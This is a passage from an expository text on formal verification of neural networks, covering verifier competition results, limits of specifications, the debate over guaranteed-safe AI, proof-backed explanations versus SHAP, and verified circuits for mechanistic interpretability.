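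An annual competition has compared verifiers since 2020. It had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Questions about the collision-avoidance networks originally took between seconds and days to settle, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

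The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, which bounds units with straight lines, as in the small example. It tunes the lines to tighten the bounds, then branches where the bounds are still too loose. It uses graphics processors for speed. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
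|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
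| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool answered every question about VGGNet-16 but left 77 of 200 unanswered about vision transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. The questions weren't equally hard, however. Some of those about VGGNet-16 allowed only a single pixel to change, while the transformer benchmark excluded pictures that a simple method could verify easily and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The tool's 123 answers out of 200 therefore don't show how often it would succeed on ordinary pictures.

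Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, also pose a mathematical problem because their attention layers use exponentials to calculate how much each part of the input should count, then multiply the results by other quantities that depend on the input. A verifier can split a unit like those in the small example into two straight pieces and handle each exactly, but splitting an exponential leaves two shorter curves, with some error remaining in each. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is one of several recent papers on tighter bounds for transformers.

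The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly, and the specifications allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 specifications and received full marks. This result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had filtered out most pictures with counterexamples, and they warned that the benchmark might therefore not expose a tool that reports false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

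The networks whose sizes Ladner and colleagues list are all far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters. Some researchers accept weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger networks. Two of the competing tools can use a statistical method that scales better but guarantees a result only with a certain probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues probabilistic bounds for language models.

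### What the specification leaves out

Proofs are a good answer to Bau's objection that tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale of 256 levels. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, a single picture has up to 3^3072, or about 10^1,466, possible versions, and a proof covers them all. But moving the object slightly to the left can change many values by more than one level, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting picture.

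The region also surrounds a picture that somebody has already labelled. One competition benchmark uses networks that researchers trained to make such proofs possible. One of these networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the test pictures, its answer was correct and a verifier proved that no permitted change would alter it. For the same kind of network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The user would have to run the verifier again for a new picture. Because that picture would have no label, a successful proof would show only that the network's answer was stable.

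A specification may also fail to match what people care about. The sentence classifiers in the table detect, for example, whether somebody is asking a chatbot if it is human. To describe all the ways of asking a question, the designers generated variations of a sentence and used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, which they treated as the coordinates of a point. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the points. A proof covers every point in the box, but it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any sentence.

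Many desirable properties have no formal specification. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a car ten metres ahead, which is partly why engineers train networks for such tasks. One benchmark uses a second network, a generator, to specify the pictures. The generator produces a road scene from a chosen distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the network being verified estimates the distance from that scene. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. A proof covers every scene the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but a camera on a real road may record scenes outside that set.

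A counterexample shows only that the network and the specification disagree. In a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity questions about the collision-avoidance networks, four tools found a counterexample for every question. Monotonicity in income was a sensible requirement for the bank's network, but an aircraft's best manoeuvre needn't change in one direction as its speed rises. The benchmark's designers had not yet sent Ladner and colleagues a description of it, so readers can't tell whether the 50 violations are faults in the networks.

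### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round their results. Even if a verifier proves that an applicant's score is at least zero, the bank's computer might round a score of zero to a slightly negative number and refuse the loan. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

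In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to penalise tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases for every computer. One tool, PyRAT, has a mode that accounts for rounding, though only on ordinary processors.

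Verifiers also contain bugs. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 incorrect results, which its developer blamed on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Even alpha-beta-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers. Organisers can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim of proof is more dangerous because people detect it only if somebody knows the answer or another tool finds a counterexample.

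The competition's tables also count some answers as "verified" even though they are not proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports success if none of them is forbidden. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound", but SobolBox earned points for 115 of them on the collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

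### Whether proofs need readers

In 1979, De Millo, Richard Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification would never play the role in software engineering that proof plays in mathematics. On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it and use the result. They estimated that only "a tiny fraction" of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year win the belief of any sizable group of mathematicians (quoted in Koenig, 2014, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*). They argued that a program's proof of correctness is even less likely to find readers, and added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing.

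In a *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, a manager named Allan Pomerantz thanked the journal for explaining why he shouldn't look for proofs that his company's programs were correct. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credited the paper with excellent observations but criticized it for offering a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted, though he conceded that there were quite a few such supporters.

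Automation has weakened part of the 1979 argument. If the bank retrains its network every month, it can run the verifier again, whereas writing a proof by hand might take longer than the network stays in use. Nobody needs to read the proof either, because a computer can check thousands of cases like the two in the small example. People can instead examine the checking program, which may be much shorter than the verifier.

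But the competition also supports De Millo and colleagues' argument. The organisers found errors by comparing tools, rerunning counterexamples and setting questions with known answers. This is a social process, although the participants examine programs more than proofs. It may become more important as fewer people write the programs themselves. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave no incorrect results in the competition's tests, which is good evidence of its quality but not a proof that it is correct.

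A checking program also can't verify that the specification matches what people wanted. De Millo and colleagues opened an earlier version of their paper with a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone who proposes replacing an intuitive idea of correctness with a precise definition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" No proof can show this, so the regulator still has to read the specification and decide whether it expresses fair lending.

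### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) want proofs to show much more than that small changes to a picture don't affect how a network classifies it. They argue that once an AI system is powerful or risky enough, its developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety, as the builders of critical infrastructure do. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, is a co-author.

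In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The drone controller in the competition is a small example. Its specification requires a quantity resembling energy to keep falling as the drone moves, so that the drone settles at its target. Its world model is a small network that approximates the equations of flight in two dimensions. The 68 proofs apply only to this approximation, so engineers would have to test separately how well it matches a real drone in the wind.

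In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this last step can't succeed for the systems that matter most. Verification derives guarantees from completely specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set. Even with complete rules, he adds, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification dismiss them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that a proposal that depends on modelling human biology would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

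The best reply is that engineers can choose what to build. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a writer who appears to be Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. He expects adversaries to become more powerful over the next decade, which would make proofs more necessary, and AI to become better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to find. He also concedes that the transition may involve great hardship and loss of life.

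This reply works for systems with a narrow job. A world model for collision avoidance mostly has to describe how aircraft move, and engineers can allow for errors by requiring a wider margin. Investigators can also use a proof to narrow their search after an accident, since if the verifier and the computer worked properly, the fault must lie in the world model or the specification. But if the bank wanted to prove that its loans would never push a borrower into poverty, its world model would have to predict illness, redundancy and divorce, and the proof would be no more reliable than those predictions. Dickson's objection is strongest for general-purpose systems that deal with people, because almost everything that could go wrong involves things nobody can model exactly.

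Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, recommends in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that people use powerful networks to write ordinary programs, along with proofs that the programs are correct, rather than assume they must deploy the networks directly. When his group tested AI systems on this task, the systems succeeded 27 per cent of the time with the proof language Lean, 44 per cent with Rust and 82 per cent with Dafny. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because he thinks anyone who gave up generally capable AI for it would be uncompetitive.

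Tegmark's approach could work well for the bank, whose eleven-number network is already equivalent to a three-line program. A larger lending model might have a readable replacement that is nearly as accurate. The approach is much harder to apply to the traffic-sign classifiers, because somebody would first have to specify what a stop sign looks like.

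## Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also check an explanation. The bank's claim that income and debt are a sufficient reason for refusing its applicant is a specification, so the verifier can try to prove it.

Formally, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every input z

where the features in S keep the applicant's values and the remaining features, R, take theirs from z. The list of all her features always qualifies. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient reason, which stops being sufficient if anyone removes a feature from it. Many papers call this an abductive explanation. It need not be the smallest sufficient reason.

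### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, then goes through them one by one, freeing each one to take any value and running the verifier to check whether the output can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. Otherwise the feature stays free. One pass is enough, because freeing more features later only gives the output more ways to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed will still have to. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm has to keep that feature, and the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

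Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor (x₁), and anyone who has both a job (x₂) and savings (x₃):

f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

One applicant has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1. If the algorithm frees x₁ first, the loan is still approved because the job and the savings are fixed. The algorithm then has to keep x₂, because the lender refuses applicants who have savings but no guarantor or job. It keeps x₃ for the same reason, and the result is {x₂, x₃}. If the algorithm frees x₂ and x₃ first, it has to keep x₁, and the result is {x₁}. These are the two minimal sufficient reasons, and the order of the features determines which one the applicant sees.

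Shapley values instead measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. The lender approves five of the eight possible combinations of features, so the average output is 5/8 if all eight are equally likely. The applicant's output is 1, and the difference of 3/8 is divided into 5/24 for the guarantor and 2/24 each for the job and the savings.

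The reason {x₁} shows that the applicant would still get the loan if she lost her job and spent her savings, but not that she could get it without the guarantor. The reason {x₂, x₃} shows that she could, but not that the guarantor alone was enough. The Shapley values cover all three features and rank the guarantor first, but they don't show that without a guarantor, a job helps only if she also has savings. They also don't determine the sufficient reasons. For example, a model that computes a score of 1/4, plus 5/12 for a guarantor and 1/6 each for a job and savings, also gives this applicant an output of 1 and the same three Shapley values. But under this model her score falls if she loses any one of the features, so her only sufficient reason contains all three.

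To know what could make her lose the loan, she needs both sufficient reasons. A change can reverse the decision only if it breaks both, so she would have to lose the guarantor and either the job or the savings. In general, the minimal sets of features whose change can reverse an output are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every minimal sufficient reason, as *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes.

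### The logical case against SHAP

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors have used sufficient reasons to argue that SHAP scores can mislead people. They call a feature relevant to an output if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. They have then built models for which SHAP ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones. One of the simplest, from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, has two yes-or-no features:

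| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the output of 1 for the input (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient reason and x₂ is irrelevant. SHAP uses the average output for each set of fixed features. With all four inputs equally likely, the average is 3/4 if neither feature is fixed, 1 if only x₁ is, 5/4 if only x₂ is, and 1 if both are. The scores are

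φ₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

The feature that determines the output gets a SHAP value of zero, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit. These values are exact, so a better approximation wouldn't change them. Switching between the interventional and observational versions of SHAP wouldn't change them either, because the two versions agree when the features are independent.

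Fixing x₁ before x₂ raises the average output by 1/4, and fixing it after x₂ lowers the average by 1/4, so the score for x₁ averages to zero. The credit for x₂ comes entirely from inputs with x₁ = 0, where changing x₂ moves the output from −1/2 to 3/2. Marques-Silva and Huang's general method is to adjust a model's outputs on inputs like these, far from the one being explained, until the scores are wrong.

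Their early examples were classifiers with numbered classes, and averaging class numbers arguably makes little sense. Later examples don't have this weakness. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model of two real-valued features whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The only relevant feature still gets a score of zero.

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't want to abandon Shapley values. They keep the formula but replace the average output, v(S), with

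v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise

A feature's corrected score is then the share of orders in which fixing that feature completes a sufficient reason. Political scientists have measured voting power this way since the 1950s, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the lender's applicant, the guarantor gets 2/3, and the job and the savings get 1/6 each. An irrelevant feature always gets zero, and renumbering the classes doesn't affect the scores.

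Nobody has found a fast way to compute these scores exactly, so the group's tool, nuSHAP, estimates them from random orders of the features. The estimate still requires checking a huge number of sets for sufficiency, which would take far too long with a verifier. For complex models, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs and counts a set as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. This is a form of testing, so the scores no longer come with a proof about the network. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not fully match the model. In their test on handwritten digits, the sample held about 2,900 inputs for images of 784 pixels.

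They compared the top five features under nuSHAP with the top five under SHAP, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. When they ranked SHAP's scores by absolute size, the average overlap was 0.84 on a small flower data set, 0.31 on census records and 0 on the digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which the flower result contradicts, and that SHAP was misleading in almost all the tests, which holds only if their own scores are the right standard. The experiment shows that the choice of definition often matters on ordinary data.

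Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. They quote a recent defence of the method by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who point to its demonstrated effectiveness, discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour.

A better defence of SHAP is that relevance leaves out part of what people mean by importance. The refused applicant's only minimal sufficient reason is her income and debt, so her late payments are irrelevant and their corrected score is zero, whereas their Shapley value was −30. But those two late payments raise the income she would need to get the loan from 65 to 105. The corrected score doesn't reflect this because it measures only whether a decision can change, not how far the applicant is from changing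 it. A score of zero is therefore useful if she wants to know what settled the refusal, but not if she plans to apply again.

This defence doesn't justify the zero for x₁ in the two-feature example. Changing x₁ changes the output whatever x₂ is, so a user who took the zero to mean that x₁ had no effect would be wrong.

### From tiny networks to traffic signs

In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the deletion algorithm to neural networks, using a general-purpose optimisation program, or solver, to check each feature. They let a free feature take any value in its range, which is the most demanding version of the problem. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues sped up this version in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) by trying interval arithmetic first.

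One of their examples has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The score for class A is h₁ + h₂, and the score for class B is h₁ − h₂. At the input (0.7, 0.2) the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts A. If x₂ is free to vary, interval arithmetic puts A's score between 1.1 and 1.7 and B's between 0.4 and 1.0. A's score is always higher, so x₂ can stay free without a call to the solver. If x₁ is free instead, the two ranges overlap and the solver is needed. The scores tie whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂, so x₁ belongs in the explanation.

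The intervals help even when they overlap. If they show that a unit's sum never changes sign, the solver doesn't have to split that unit into cases. Across the networks that Gomes and colleagues tested, this removed between about a third and two-thirds of the solver's yes-or-no variables.

For a network with 64 inputs and six layers of 12 units, the average time per explanation fell from 19 seconds to 2. For one with 784 inputs and six layers of 8 units, it fell from about 460 seconds to 126. On several of the smaller networks the new method was slower, because computing the intervals took longer than the solver would have. None of the networks had more than about a hundred units, so even the improved method was tested only on networks much smaller than the image classifiers people use.

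VeriX (Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, 2023) is one of several methods that make the problem easier by restricting the inputs. As in local robustness, a free pixel can move only a small distance ε from its original value. VeriX also tries to free the pixels to which the output is least sensitive first, since the verifier is most likely to prove that these can vary without changing the prediction.

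Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, keep the restricted region and also shrink the network. They merge units that behave alike and replace them with an interval that covers all their possible outputs. If a set of features is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm runs it on the original network. If it holds there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the units and adds another 10 per cent at each step.

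A small worked example tests whether one feature out of three is enough to guarantee class 2. With all the hidden units merged, the score for class 2 lies between 17 and 59 and the score for class 1 between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the feature is sufficient. After the algorithm splits off one unit, the ranges narrow to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22. They no longer overlap, which proves, without using the full network, that the feature is sufficient.

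They tested the method on three image classifiers, the first with seven layers of 200 units. The table gives the average time per image, and the average number of pixels in the explanation when they stopped the search after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| Images | Pixels | ε | Seconds, full network | Seconds, merged networks | Pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 204 |
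| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 231 |

With the full network and the same time limits, the explanations had between 409 and 502 pixels. Merging therefore helps a lot, but explaining one traffic sign still takes nearly three hours.

Bassan and colleagues also checked two older methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for nearly sufficient sets by sampling. The test allowed only tiny changes to the pixels outside each explanation. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the photographs. SIS did worse on all three, and on the digits it was also slower than the method with proofs.

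### Proofs about one dangerous mistake

Checking pixels one at a time against every possible wrong answer takes a lot of computation, and some wrong answers matter much more than others. For a car's software, mistaking a stop sign for a "no passing" sign may be less serious than mistaking it for a speed limit of 60. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a system that lets the user choose which mistake to check. If the user chooses the speed limit, ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the network's choice between that sign and the stop sign. It then looks for the longest list of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, for which a verifier can prove that the speed limit's score stays below the stop sign's when those pixels change by up to ε.

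If a list passes, every shorter list passes too, so ViTaX can find the longest passing list by repeatedly halving the search range. An image of 1,024 pixels needs about ten checks, compared with 1,024 for the deletion algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that, on their measure, the explanations were over 30 per cent more faithful than those of existing methods.

Unlike a sufficient reason, which lists the pixels that stay fixed, ViTaX lists the pixels that may change while the rest stay fixed. These pixels seemed most likely to make the model mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign, but the proof shows that changing them by up to ε can't do so. The other pixels are therefore enough to rule out the speed limit sign, though a smaller set might be too. The proof covers only the mistake that the user named, so the same changes might still make the model classify the stop sign as "no passing".

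### What an applicant or an engineer can do with them

Sufficient reasons are easiest to use when a model has few features and each one means something. If a letter lists an applicant's income and debt as sufficient reason for refusing her a loan, she can understand that correcting the record of her late payments wouldn't have got her the loan. An explanation of 231 pixels has to be a picture, and the viewer has to guess what the pixels have in common. Some of the pictures are still suggestive. In one of Bassan and colleagues' traffic signs, the edges of the arrow are enough without the interior. In another, the algorithm could leave the red circle around the sign out of the explanation even with the coarsest merged network.

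The proof shows that changing the red circle's pixels by up to 0.01 makes no difference. It doesn't show that the network ignores the circle, because a network that relied heavily on it could easily tolerate such a small change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the ordinary scale of 256 levels is about 0.004. The region for the photographs, where ε is 0.001, would then contain no other image on that scale.

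Restricting the inputs can also leave the explanation empty. If a network is robust to every change of up to ε in all the pixels at once, no pixel has to stay fixed, so the minimal sufficient reason is the empty set and doesn't show why the network chose its answer. The method therefore explains least about the images on which the network is most stable. To find out which pixels the network relies on, an engineer would have to make ε larger, which makes the proofs harder.

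Allowing every possible input avoids this problem but creates another. The free pixels can then form images that no camera would ever record, and a single meaningless pattern that changes the output is enough to force a pixel into the explanation. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study a compromise, in which a second model, π, decides which inputs are realistic. A set S then only has to satisfy

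if π(x_S, z_R) = 1, then f(x_S, z_R) = f(x)

for every z. Suppose that everyone with savings also has a job. The lender's applicant then has {x₃} as a sufficient reason, because the only people with savings whom the lender would refuse are people without jobs, and there are none. This explanation is shorter than {x₂, x₃}, but it becomes false as soon as a retired person with savings applies. The guarantee is only as good as π's judgement of what is realistic.

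Explanations that consider only relevant inputs can also be much harder to compute. Amir and colleagues consider a decision tree that distinguishes pictures of 0 from pictures of 1. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is easy for the tree alone, but recognising which pictures show a 0 or a 1 may require a neural network, and taking this network into account makes the problem NP-hard. They prove that, in general, the difficulty of explaining the model that recognises relevant inputs dominates the overall difficulty. A bank that chose a simple lending model because it is easy to explain could therefore lose that advantage.

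When a decision has several valid reasons, the lender can also choose which one to report, because it sets the order in which the algorithm frees the features. Suppose that x₁ in the lender's rule stood for citizenship instead of a guarantor. By freeing x₁ first, the lender could send every citizen with a job and savings a provably correct letter giving those as the reasons for the loan, and never reveal that citizens need neither. A regulator could prevent this by asking whether citizenship occurs in any minimal sufficient reason, but the full list of these reasons may be exponentially long.

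A sufficient reason also doesn't distinguish a narrow decision from a clear one. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, address this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and convert the total into a confidence between 0 and 1. They define an explanation's minimum confidence as the lowest confidence among all the inputs that match it. The user sets a threshold, and the deletion algorithm frees a feature only if the class is certain to stay the same and the confidence is certain to still meet the threshold. They found that ordinary explanations often guarantee much less confidence than the model had in the original decision, and that enforcing a threshold made them only modestly longer.

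The same idea applies to the first bank's scores. The refused applicant scored −55, but her sufficient reason, income and debt, also covers somebody with no late payments who scores −15. A reason that guaranteed a score of −40 or lower would also have to include her late payments, a feature whose corrected SHAP score is zero. Meeting the threshold doesn't show that the model is right, since a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

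No study seems to have tested proved explanations on users. Gomes and colleagues measured computing time. Bassan and colleagues measured both computing time and explanation size, relying on what they call the common assumption that a smaller explanation is easier to interpret. An experiment could show volunteers a sufficient reason and ask them to predict the model's decision after some features change. It might well reveal misunderstandings that no proof can prevent. For example, an applicant who learns that her guarantor was enough could easily conclude that she needed one.

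## Circuits with proved guarantees

A sufficient reason identifies the inputs that determine a decision but doesn't describe what happens between the inputs and the output. Researchers look for circuits to describe these intermediate steps, and a verifier can check whether a proposed circuit behaves like the network it came from.

### Testing a circuit by patching

To test a circuit, researchers leave its units running and replace the activations (output values) of all the other units, which is called patching. If the model's output stays about the same on a set of sample inputs, they conclude that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers patch with zeros, each unit's average activation, or the activations from a different input. Zeros are the simplest choice, but a unit may never output zero in normal use, so later layers may receive values unlike any they received in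 training.

Suppose somebody claims that h₁ alone is the circuit for the first bank's lending decisions. With h₂ patched to zero, the circuit's score is h₁ − 20. An applicant who earns 60, owes 30 and has never paid late gets a score of 10 from both the network and the circuit. The two also agree on everyone else for whom h₂ is zero, so a test on a sample of these people would reveal no error. But if the applicant's debt rises to 35, the network refuses the loan with a score of −5, while the circuit grants it with a score of 5.

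A more varied sample of applicants would soon reveal this disagreement. But in an image classifier, the circuit and the network might disagree only when hundreds of pixels change slightly in a particular combination, which a random sample is very unlikely to include.

### Two guarantees and one query

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a continuous region of inputs. Let f_G be the full network, f_C the circuit and C̄ everything outside the circuit. A circuit is input-robust if

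‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here α is a fixed set of patched values, δ is the largest difference the user will tolerate, and Z contains every input within a distance ε of some chosen examples. In the bank's case the difference is 2h₂. If Z consists of applicants who have debts from 25 to 35 and otherwise match the applicant above, the difference can reach 10. The circuit passes if δ is 10 and fails if δ is 2.

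Input robustness depends on the choice of α, which may be arbitrary. Patching robustness keeps each example xⱼ fixed and varies the patched values instead:

‖f_C(xⱼ | C̄ = α) − f_G(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z)

H(Z) is the set of activations that the units outside the circuit take when the full network runs on inputs in Z. For the applicant who owes 30, h₂ may now take any value from 0 to 5. The circuit's score can therefore fall from 10 to 0, although the network's score for her is always 10.

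A verifier normally examines one network at a time, while these conditions compare two. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a larger network that contains both the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit. For input robustness, both receive the same input, and an output is forbidden if the two scores differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit receives the fixed example and the full network receives any input in Z. Extra connections carry the activations of the units outside the circuit from the full network to their counterparts in the copy. With a third branch, the verifier can check both conditions in one query.

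The search for a circuit resembles the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons. It starts with the whole network and works from the last layer to the first, removing each component if the verifier can prove that what remains still meets the condition.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

One pass of the deletion algorithm is enough to find a minimal sufficient reason, but it may not be enough to find a minimal circuit, because two components may cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of six components that receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, the components are

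v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the network returns x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also returns x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some component whose removal breaks it | All six components |
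| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing only v₂ leaves v₃ uncancelled, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The pair {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, which neither member can compute alone, but it has one more component than {v₁}.

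Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five components changes the output. The full network better shows the difference between the two properties, because v₆ can be removed without changing the output but v₁ can't. On this network, a greedy search that works back from v₆ removes v₆, finds that it can't remove any other single component, and returns five components when one would have been enough.

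The stronger kinds of minimality generally take more checks. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven checks, while the greedy search needs 72. Repeating the greedy search until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality but could take 2,628 checks.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Requiring both kinds of robustness at once ensures this under two conditions. The region that supplies the patched values must contain the region of inputs, and any activations that two parts of the network can have separately must also be possible together. The second condition is demanding. For example, units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) violate it, because each can be positive but not both for the same input.

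A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the full network. Under the same assumption, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set. Sufficient reasons and the changes that reverse a decision are related in the same way. Searching only the small blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. On 50 images of digits, the search covered blocking sets of up to three neurons and took thousands of verifier queries per image. In some runs, the size of the greedy circuit equaled the bound. In one run, the method returned an empty circuit, much as a very stable image can have an empty sufficient reason.

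### What the experiments found

Hadad and colleagues used four small image networks to compare their method with a greedy search that checked only sample inputs. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters (sets of weights applied across the image to detect one pattern) in the others. Most circuits had to account for three images, which in the three classifiers all belonged to the same class. The table gives averages for input robustness.

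| Task | Components | Circuit from samples | Proved circuit | Sample circuits that proved robust | Seconds per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 |
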